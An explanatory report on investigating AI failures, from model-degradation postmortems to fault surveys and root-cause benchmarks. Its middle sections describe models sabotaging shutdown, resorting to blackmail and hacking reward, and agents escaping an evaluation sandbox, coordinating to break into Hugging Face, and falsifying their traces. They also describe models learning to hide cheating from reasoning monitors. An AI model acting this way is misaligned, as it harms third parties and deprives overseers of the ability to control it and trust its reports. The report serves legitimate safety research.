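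He describes his own success, but OpenAI accepted the correction and thanked him in its release notes. The bug affected only computers with certain software configurations, and it took effect before most of the logging began. OpenAI's engineers had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits and attributed this to the model's persistence. Slow libraries could produce the same symptom, though nobody has shown how many of those cases they explain. The bug began after the first complaints, so it cannot have caused the whole decline.

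In July 2026, Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, compared a handful of reports that the model had deleted users' files. He found that this happened most often when three conditions occurred together: the user had given Codex full access without protections, the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder, and it then deleted the real one by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each condition could occur many times without harm, so a search for a single responsible change would probably have failed.

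### Was the degradation deliberate?

Many users believed a simpler explanation, that the companies had made their models worse on purpose. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports a widespread suspicion that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, a more powerful model. Anthropic had a motive, since by its own account demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026).

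Anthropic has denied the accusation each time. In 2025 it said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A denial alone is weak evidence, because a company would issue one whether or not the accusation was true, so the details of the faults are more useful.

Three facts count against the idea that a secret measure to save computing power caused these particular faults. Putting Thai characters in English answers saves no computing power. The caching bug used more of it, because Anthropic had to process the same conversations again. When the company fixed the compiler bug in 2025, it chose a slightly less efficient method.

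The lower effort setting, by contrast, was a deliberate choice. It used fewer tokens, and Anthropic knew that its tests showed slightly lower intelligence. But the company announced the change to users in the program and let them reverse it. "Deliberate degradation" is a fair description if it means a conscious trade of quality for speed and cost, but not if it means a secret one. InfoQ quotes a user who suspected that the plan to delete old reasoning was also about saving money. Cost was part of the plan, since Anthropic wanted to make idle sessions cheaper for users to resume, but the published evidence doesn't show how much the company's own costs mattered.

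A commenter on Cherny's post, who claimed to have written the AMD report, said that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load, and only for subscribers. This claim is testable because, if it is true, the same task at the same settings should get less reasoning at busy times, and less through a subscription than through the API, the paid connection that other software uses. Another reader asked for such a comparison, but nobody in the discussion provided one. The commenter also said that reasoning had been low almost round the clock, but if it varied with load, it should have been higher at quiet times.

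Other reports don't fit Anthropic's account either. The company says the API was unaffected, yet two people in the same discussion described similar trouble with Claude in other companies' programs. They may have noticed ordinary mistakes because people were talking about a decline, or there may have been another fault. Axios also mentions the possibility that users' standards had risen.

The most widely shared measurement was misleading. In April 2026 the company BridgeMind reported that Opus 4.6's accuracy on its test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Calcraft, an independent researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the tasks the two tests shared, he found a fall of only about two points, which could easily be chance.

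Anthropic's general denials, such as its April 2026 statement "We never intentionally degrade our models," became less convincing that June. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had placed invisible restrictions on Claude Fable 5 to stop people from using it to develop other AI models. The restrictions could change an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them after two days and admitted that it should have told users.

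Unlike the earlier faults, the June restrictions should have caused poor answers mainly in research on language models, with normal answers elsewhere. They are therefore weak evidence that the broad decline in spring was deliberate. But they show that a hidden, intentional limit is a realistic possibility, so an investigator should include it among the candidate faults.

Lambert writes that in 2025 a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. The quick rollback doesn't settle the question, because a company would also reverse an unpopular deliberate change. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, which is somewhat better evidence of a mistake. People who train models' behaviour at several laboratories also told Lambert they were not trying to keep users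 in the chat for longer. He finds a training error more likely, and nobody has published evidence that the flattery was deliberate.

### Companies investigating themselves

In each of these cases, the company that caused the problem chose which evidence to publish. Anthropic has an interest in blaming bugs, which sound less bad than rationing, and OpenAI has an interest in blaming a reward signal more than its haste to release. Neither published the raw logs or invited an outside team to repeat the diagnosis. Outsiders can still check parts of these accounts. Anyone can run a small program that reproduces a compiler bug, and users can inspect some of the files Claude Code saves on their computers.

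InfoQ reports that one user found the instruction to be brief still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. Other users complained that Claude Code handed parts of their work to a smaller, cheaper model more often than they expected, and Anthropic's postmortem did not discuss this. These are individual reports, but Anthropic could confirm or refute them with its records.

A published diagnosis also looks tidier than the investigation was, because a postmortem lists the changes that mattered, which the engineers had to find among hundreds of others. The Codex report is unusual in describing possible causes that were ruled out, which gives a better idea of how much work the search involved.

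Companies seldom publish postmortems for failures whose cause they never found. If restarting the servers stops the complaints, or the complaints fade without any action, there is usually nothing to publish. The known cases therefore overrepresent faults that engineers can find, and cannot be used to estimate how often investigations succeed. Even in the published cases, no company has said what share of the complaints came from the faults it found. Anthropic could estimate this by checking how many of the users who complained in August 2025 had received answers from a faulty server.

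## Finding out why an AI model misbehaved: incidents and controlled tests

Thai characters in an English answer are plainly a mistake, but it is harder to explain why an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) would switch off a safety check. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, or the task may have been impossible with the check on. Its training may have rewarded it for getting around obstacles. It may also be pursuing a hidden goal that nobody gave it. The act looks the same in each case, but developers would have to fix a different problem.

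| Explanation | Change that should stop the behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | State the instruction clearly | Rewrite the instructions |
| Badly specified test | Make honest success possible | Correct the test |
| Trained habit | Train a copy without rewarding the habit | Change the rewards |
| Hidden goal | Remove whatever the act gains for that goal | Retrain or withdraw the model |

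Unlike accident investigators, developers can usually rerun a model thousands of times and change one circumstance at a time, so they can test the entries in the middle column directly. A change that stops the failure may not reveal the whole cause. Two conditions may produce a failure together, as with the retry loop, and removing either one would end it.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them in a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when told to allow it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

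Either a drive to survive or a drive to finish the maths would explain this. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of it.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
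| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths was finished | 100% |

The last version separates the two explanations best, because a model that resists only to finish its maths has no reason to resist afterwards, while a model that wants to survive still does. Clearer wording provides weaker evidence, because a model with a mild wish to survive, which the researchers accept could exist, might still obey a firm instruction. The last version produced no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, though the rate could differ in another setting.

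The Google researchers counted a run as a success only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so the 93% of runs that failed were not necessarily sabotage. Saving its answers or looking at a file also counted as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clearer instruction also changed two things at once, settling which order took priority and telling Gemini to keep requesting problems. The second change was there because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown, so some of the apparent resistance was an attempt to comply.

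Palisade ran further tests with clearer instructions, including one that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. The Google researchers found their own wording more effective than Palisade's. With it, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Palisade replied that the Google wording had not eliminated resistance in Palisade's tests. The two groups agree that the models were mainly trying to complete the task, and Palisade says it never claimed otherwise, but this correct diagnosis did not give them a wording that works everywhere.

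The two groups disagree more with some of their readers than with each other about what the diagnosis means. One critic argued that "ambiguous instructions" makes the behaviour sound too harmless, because a model that works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its maths could reason the same way about almost any goal. One of the Google researchers answered that another instruction can limit a goal taken from an instruction, but may not limit a goal that persists from one situation to the next. A useful test, which neither group ran, would give a model its goal through training and then see whether a clear instruction still works.

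Removing the conflict ended the resistance in the maths test, but it did not end blackmail in an experiment by Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tested 16 models that could send emails and read sensitive data in a simulated company, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail. Most of the models still did so in a version where the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the model replacing them had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. An explanation that survives careful testing in one setting may therefore fail in another.

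### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Some agents escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

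Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. The day after the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

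OpenAI had already seen parts of the pattern in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's August technical report describes what happened next.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert for network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
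| 4–5 July | The package store failed under heavy use | Engineers found that agents had taken control of it, then rebuilt it and closed the security hole |
| 7 July | None | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert for unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI investigated and stopped the evaluation |

An alert for network scanning is weak evidence of a fault when engineers have told the agents to hack something. In early July the engineers found a fault, but they repaired only the security hole. The agents were still ready to look for another way out, and by 8 July they had found one. OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were.

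Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. This judgement is easier to make in hindsight, but it seems fair for 27 June, because the responders had already connected the scanning, the evaluation and the message board.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could identify the attacker only by comparing their records, because Hugging Face knew about the break-in and OpenAI knew about the agents.

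### What the outside investigators could read

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 traces. A trace is the full record of what an agent received, did and wrote, including its reasoning text (the working notes it produces before acting).

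About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The first set of about 285 traces was a poor sample because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would make the intrusion look more typical of the agents than it was. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces from agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. METR then chose 100 messages at random and looked in its traces for the agent action that had posted each one. It concluded that its traces covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

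Even the larger set had no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board, so METR's traces could not show how the participants differed from the rest. OpenAI's own figures help show the difference. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's developers believe that many tasks are impossible through the specified weakness. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning also used the board more.

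METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. It also admits that it edited the report with future cooperation from companies in mind.

### Answers or the scorer

The first explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and OpenAI still describes the incident as cheating by finding solutions online. METR judged that most agents were more interested in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, than in the solutions.

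Its best evidence is that the agents kept working after they could generate the correct flag for any task, which they had worked out how to do within hours of setting up the board. An agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted the flag and stopped. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their traces and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked.

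The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up this check, so according to METR the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

METR also used AI agents to label the motives in the traces of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest period. The labelling agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 traces and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Most of the attackers expressed both motives, so these counts do little to distinguish the two explanations. When the labelling agents had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of traces and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not check the labels carefully.

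The flags are stronger evidence than the labels, because stealing answers doesn't explain why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. But the flags don't completely rule out the other motive. A genuine solution would also have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined, although many agents had decided that their task had no genuine solution.

Each explanation suggests a different repair. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI should keep the answers out of reach. If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks and telling agents accurately how the scoring works would help more. Neither repair would address the agents' willingness to break into another company's systems.

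Misreading the instructions does not explain that willingness well. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

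The instructions and software around a model still seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness of its commercial programming assistant, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. The drop suggests that a model that has learned a rule can still need a stronger reminder to follow it.

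### Habits learned in training

OpenAI also searched the records of earlier training runs for the origin of the behaviour. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. It took control of more of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

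Attempts of this kind became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents, such as sharing forbidden data, rose sharply, although unauthorised messages overall did not become much more frequent. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, which rewards cooperating with other agents.

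This account fits the later behaviour well, but the cheating and that behaviour could have increased together for another reason. A direct test would be to train a copy of the model without rewarding the cheating and run it on the same tasks, but OpenAI's report does not describe such an experiment. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the original model after the incident, which was a sensible safety measure but meant that METR could not question it. Questioning had been very useful in the shutdown dispute.

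According to The Decoder, METR proposes that future investigations also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address the cause. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions, so the explanation that attributes the misbehaviour to training relies on OpenAI's own account.

### Searching for a planted goal

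The agents in July discussed their aims openly. To test whether investigators can detect a goal that a model conceals, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers in its training would prefer, including odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes, and not to reveal this aim.

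Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing its hidden objective, and looked inside it with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns that people can often interpret. The hidden objective explained why the model added chocolate to a savoury dish, which looks like a harmless quirk on its own, and it also explained other quirks that seemed to have nothing to do with food. Documents in the training data showed what connected them.

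Four teams are too few to show that access alone made the difference, because the teams also differed in skill and approach. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Marks and colleagues taught the model about the scorers through documents that an investigator could find by searching, and an accidental goal might leave no such documents. Anthropic later built AI agents to do the same kind of search. A single attempt usually failed, but combining findings from many attempts worked better.

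Users and outside researchers can usually only converse with a commercial model, so they may collect many symptoms and still be unable to tell a hidden goal from a set of separate quirks.

### One internal cause for many symptoms

In 2025, OpenAI researchers found another case in which seemingly unrelated symptoms had a common cause. Training a model on bad answers in one narrow subject, such as incorrect advice about cars, can make it give harmful answers about other subjects. A developer who saw only the symptoms might look for a separate fault in each subject.

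The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. One pattern, associated in ordinary text with morally dubious characters, had become much more active. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model made it give harmful answers, and weakening it in the damaged model improved the answers. A small amount of further training on correct answers also largely repaired the damage.

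This is stronger evidence than the rise in cheating during OpenAI's training runs, because the researchers both increased and decreased the suspected cause, and the behaviour changed accordingly. The pattern can show that several kinds of bad answer have the same source inside the model, but to complete the diagnosis, the developers must still find out which training examples made that source more active.

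### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text gives investigators a record of what a model was considering at the time. They rarely have such a record after an accident with human operators. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, had to reconstruct their thinking from memory. But reasoning text may leave out what influenced the model's decision, so investigators need to test the explanation it gives.

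The shutdown experiments checked a model's stated reasons against its behaviour. In the version with an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini wrote in its reasoning text in every failed run that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. If this was the real reason, the resistance should have stopped once the maths was done, and it did. In 89% of those failed runs, the text also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which Gemini's actions alone would not have revealed. METR had similar text for the attack on Hugging Face but could not repeat the events under different conditions.

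Training can also make a model's reasoning text less useful. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. For this reason, OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning text. METR thinks this may be why the agents in July put so much effort into disguising their actions and so little into disguising their reasoning.

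Many of the traces in the July incident were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. These AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

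A second analyst running on the same model suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. Agreement between two such analysts adds little evidence because they share a model. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysts but says it cannot rule it out. Using a different company's model and having people read a larger sample of traces would have provided more independent checks.

### When an agent can change its own symptoms

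Some of the agents had also falsified parts of their traces. They developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. METR found altered results in at least 96 traces (about 7%) and clear interest in tampering in at least 20%. In every case it examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

All the alterations that METR found were small, obvious tests. METR argues that if agents had moved on to serious tampering, it should also have found some intermediate attempts. This is reasonable, but an agent that had become good at tampering might leave nothing to find. If a falsified trace looks exactly like an honest one, a clean trace is equally likely with or without tampering (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is no evidence against tampering.

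OpenAI and METR also describe the tampering differently. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its scorers and monitors, while METR found false results in the traces OpenAI gave it. The two may be referring to different logs, but neither report explains the difference.

OpenAI is now extending its automatic monitoring of reasoning text to training and evaluations. It says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what the attack looked like. An alert would also have prevented the attack only if someone had stopped the evaluation, and the staff who received the alert on 27 June let it continue.

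Monitoring is more reliable if some of the records are kept where the agent can't reach them. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, and the stolen passwords and keys linked the attack to OpenAI without anyone relying on an agent's own account. Such records are better evidence of what an agent did than of why, so investigators still need the reasoning text, which they can check against the records. If a trace shows a harmless command while a network log shows a connection to another company at the same moment, the mismatch is a symptom of tampering.

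## Fault surveys and tests of automated diagnosis

An engineer who suspects a fault in an AI agent wants to know how often each possible fault occurs (its base rate) and which symptoms it usually causes (its row in the codebook). Researchers have begun to collect this information from bug and incident reports. Others have given AI models the recorded readings from failures and measured how often the models identified the right fault.

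### Common faults in AI agents

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source projects for building and running AI agents. They collected the projects' closed bug reports and accepted code changes, then used keywords and GPT-4.1 to remove items that did not concern a fault, leaving 13,602. They read a random sample of 385 of these, chosen to keep the same mix of project types.

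They sorted the faults into 34 types. The largest group, with 155 faults, lay in the infrastructure around the agent, such as installation and error handling. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, though this group includes mundane errors such as a wrong model setting. Four root causes accounted for about three-quarters of the total:

- **Data schema mismatches (28.0%).** One component sends data in a form that the next does not expect.
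- **Dependency drift (21.9%).** An outside software library changes, and the agent's code no longer works with it.
- **State management complexity (14.1%).** Parts of the agent hold inconsistent records of what has happened so far.
- **Model interface instability (11.6%).** A model provider changes how other programs must call its model.

These shares are base rates for faults that developers report and repair in popular public Python projects. A failed installation produces an error message and probably a bug report, while a plausible wrong answer may produce neither. Odd behaviour by the agent made up only 6.8% of the symptoms. A company running a commercial chatbot should expect a different mix. The percentages are slightly uncertain because the published tables account for only 352 symptoms and 361 root causes, rather than 385 of each.

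Shah and colleagues then asked 145 developers how relevant each fault type was to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of the developers said the list broadly matched their experience. More than half of the respondents had worked with AI agents for less than a year. One respondent pointed out that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong", which the list does not clearly separate from badly formatted output. The survey supports the list of faults, but Shah and colleagues did not ask developers whether the links between symptoms and causes were right.

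### What an association rule measures

Shah and colleagues searched for those links using association rules, which record how often two labels occur together. A rule's support is the share of all cases that have both labels, and its confidence is the share of cases with the first label that also have the second.

For example, 28 faults showed up as an error while installing a required library, and dependency drift was the root cause of 26 of them. The rule "installation error, therefore dependency drift" has a support of 6.8% (26 of all 385 faults) and a confidence of 93% (26 of the 28 faults with an installation error).

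| Symptom | Root cause | Cases with both | Support | Confidence | Share of this cause among all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation error | Dependency drift | 26 | 6.8% | 93% | 22% |
| Build error | Dependency drift | 18 | 4.7% | 56% | 22% |
| Odd agent behaviour | State management complexity | 12 | 3.1% | 50% | 14% |
| Error in calling the model | Model interface instability | 10 | 2.6% | 45% | 12% |
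| Unhandled exception | Error propagation failure | 19 | 4.9% | 42% | 8% |

The last column is needed to judge how informative a symptom is. Build errors point to dependency drift with higher confidence than unhandled exceptions (errors that no part of the program catches) point to error propagation failures, but dependency drift is common anyway. A build error makes dependency drift about 2.6 times as likely, whereas an unhandled exception makes an error propagation failure about five times as likely.

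Only the first rule would justify acting on a single symptom. When an agent behaves oddly, state management is the best place to look first, but the fault will be elsewhere about half the time. That estimate is based on 12 cases out of 24, so the true share could be from about 31% to 69%.

A rule's confidence also depends on whether it runs from fault to symptom or from symptom to fault. Poor exception handling led to an unhandled exception in 18 of 27 cases (67%), but only 18 of the 45 unhandled exceptions (40%) came from that fault. Failed agent steps led to runtime errors in 42% of cases, but only 16% of runtime errors came from failed agent steps. An engineer who starts from a symptom needs the second percentage in each pair. Shah and colleagues confuse the two directions when they use a rule about display faults to advise developers who have seen a display error, although the difference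 there is small (77% and 67%).

Shah and colleagues say that their rules do not establish causation. Two labels can occur together by chance or because both reflect something else, such as the type of project. The labels can also overlap in meaning. "Installation error" and "dependency drift" nearly describe the same event, and the same researchers assigned both after reading the same report.

The study recorded only one symptom for each fault, so it cannot show whether two or three symptoms together would identify the cause more reliably.

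### Failures that go unnoticed for days

Bug reports seldom record how long a fault went unnoticed. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports from systems that combine components such as a document search, a language model and outside tools. They classified 51% of the incidents as silent failures, which took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

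In one incident, a company's search tool converted documents and users' questions into lists of numbers called embeddings, then compared them to find relevant documents. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the program that converted questions kept using the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained. A simple monitor could have caught the drop in similarity, which was a clear symptom.

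The incidents are not a random sample of failures. Each had to have a documented root cause, which excludes silent failures that nobody noticed or explained. That would make both the 51% and the 4.2 days too low. But engineers may not write reports about crashes they fix in ten minutes, which would make the 51% too high. The reports don't show which effect is larger.

Fifty-three of the 150 reports come from a few private companies, so outsiders can't check them. At least one published anecdote is technically doubtful. Paul and Nandy say that passing a threshold of 0.85 between a Python program and a TypeScript program changed it to 0.85000000000000001, which failed an equality test and dropped 23% of the results. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format that cannot distinguish these two values, so the test should have passed unless something else changed the number.

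Paul and Nandy also built a system with six components and introduced 23 faults into it, one for each type in their list. Checks on the quality of what one component passed to the next caught 73% of the silent failures. This supports placing indicators between components. But the researchers chose both the faults and the checks, and tested them on only one system, so the checks may do worse on faults that nobody had foreseen.

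### Failures of the measurements themselves

Sometimes the indicator is at fault. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. The code was supposed to calculate a correction separately for each token, but with one setting it used an average over the whole answer. These details are uncertain because the title the paper gives for the repair describes the opposite substitution. The usual training measurements still looked normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, which did not depend on the faulty calculation.

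Test scores can mislead in a similar way. If a model's training data includes the test questions, its score rises just as it would if the model had improved. Engineers can tell which happened by testing the model on questions written after they collected the training data.

The paper separates failures that an available check would have caught from failures that no available signal could reveal. This distinction is useful for diagnosis because the two kinds need different responses. Within days, a company can add a missing check for private data in a chatbot's answers. But if its only measure of quality is a score the model has learned to exploit, the company needs a new source of evidence, such as human judgements.

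Of the 50 incidents described as real in the abstract, 36 came from public records, and the author constructed the other 14 as composites of anonymised company failures. The main result, which excludes the composites, is that 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) were silent. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 37% to 68%. Five of the 19 were evaluation failures, which the author counts as silent by definition. Without that category, the figure is 14 of 31 (45%).

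The author labelled all the incidents. A second engineer, who wrote one of the studies that the paper cites, labelled 20 of them and agreed every time. This shows that two people could apply the categories consistently, but not that the sample is representative. One of the paper's opening examples, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, was conventional software. The result is similar to Paul and Nandy's. Together they make it plausible that silent failures are common, but both collections include only failures that somebody eventually discovered.

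### Finding the cause of a cloud failure

Fault surveys start with failures that people have already explained, whereas a test of automated diagnosis gives a program the readings without the explanation. OpenRCA is a well-known test of this kind, with 335 failures from the large software systems of a bank, a telecommunications company and an online marketplace. Each system is made up of many small programs that call one another and record measurements, logs and the paths of requests.

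In the task described in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), a program receives the records from a 30-minute period, about 2 gigabytes in the paper's version, and must identify one or two root causes. Depending on the question, it names the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time the fault began, or a combination of these. The time must be right to within a minute, and a case counts as solved only if every requested item is correct.

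When OpenRCA first appeared, the best result was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 with software designed for the task. By July 2026, the strongest earlier results Gopal and Krishnan found came from RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows. It solved 40% of the bank cases, 34% of the marketplace cases and 47% of the telecommunications cases. Without its file of fault-handling rules, it solved 10% to 16%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

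These results need some caution, partly because entrants measure their own accuracy and submit it to Microsoft's official *OpenRCA* page. A single average can also hide large differences between systems. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined OpenRCA and two other families of tests, covering 11 systems, and warns engineers not to assume that the overall winner is the best choice for their own system. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that some cases lack the evidence needed to identify the cause. Traversal sells diagnostic software and has its own competing test, but the criticism matters because no method can reliably solve such a case.

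Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate failures caused by missing evidence from those caused by bad reasoning. They gave a second AI agent the correct answer and asked it to find a chain of evidence leading there. If it found one, they counted the original failure as a reasoning error. They acknowledge that this method underestimates how often evidence was missing, because someone who knows the answer, like an accident investigator working in hindsight, can see a path they would not have found from the readings alone.

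### Knowing which pattern goes with which fault

Gopal and Krishnan also ran the experiment closest to a test of the codebook idea. They gave every version of their program, which ran on GPT-5.2, the same abnormal readings, extracted in advance. Only some versions also received rules about which readings distinguish one fault from another. An AI agent had derived these rules from failures in one installation of the marketplace software, and the researchers tested them on a second installation.

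| Rules supplied | Cases solved, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 (14%) |
| Rules written from only the names of the faults and measurements | 15 (19%) |
| Rules written with an AI assistant from a selection of past failures | 19 (24%) |
| Rules derived from detailed reports on past failures | 28 (36%) |

The increase from 11 to 28 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. All the versions had the same readings, so the gain came from better knowledge of what the readings meant. This is consistent with the accident at Three Mile Island, where the crew had the important readings but a false description of a leak.

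The rules might help much less on an unfamiliar system, because the agent that derived them knew the correct answers for the first installation, and the two installations share the same structure and types of fault. Even with the rules, the program failed on almost two-thirds of the cases.

### The loudest anomaly and the earliest one

A test could reward a crude strategy if the faulty component usually has the most abnormal reading. Gopal and Krishnan checked this with a program that ranks components by the size of their largest anomaly. In one marketplace installation, the program ranked the faulty component among its top three in 64.3% of cases, which was better than four established statistical methods for discovering causes.

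However, the researchers had told the program which group of measurements to search. Without that help, its success rate fell from 64.3% to 14.3%, close to chance. On this test, picking the largest anomaly therefore works fairly well only after somebody has narrowed the search to the right part of the system. The 64.3% is also not comparable with the scores for solving a complete case, because the program only had to name the component and had three attempts.

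Diagnosis is difficult partly because visible symptoms may appear several services away from the source of a fault, as the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* explains. A slow database can delay the program that calls it, and that program then delays the payment service, where customers notice the problem. The payment service may have the largest anomaly, although nothing in it is broken.

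Some early anomalies have nothing to do with the failure, so it is risky to assume that whatever changed first is the cause. Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's diagnostic agent often did not examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. Their own program at first followed a five-step procedure that favoured the component whose trouble began first. Removing this preference solved a net eight more cases, and removing the whole procedure raised the number solved from 11 to 22. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction.

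Another test, ITBench-AA, whose results are on Hugging Face, penalises a program for listing symptoms alongside the true cause, so a program cannot score well by naming everything abnormal. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. Longer investigations did not necessarily give better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

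*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) studies the reasoning that leads to wrong answers. It reports 48,000 runs on simulated failure scenarios with six models and sorts the mistakes into 16 kinds. The researchers chose open models that a company could run on its own computers, including some with only three or four billion parameters, so the results are more useful for recognising types of mistake than for judging the strongest commercial models.

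### The agent and the decisive step

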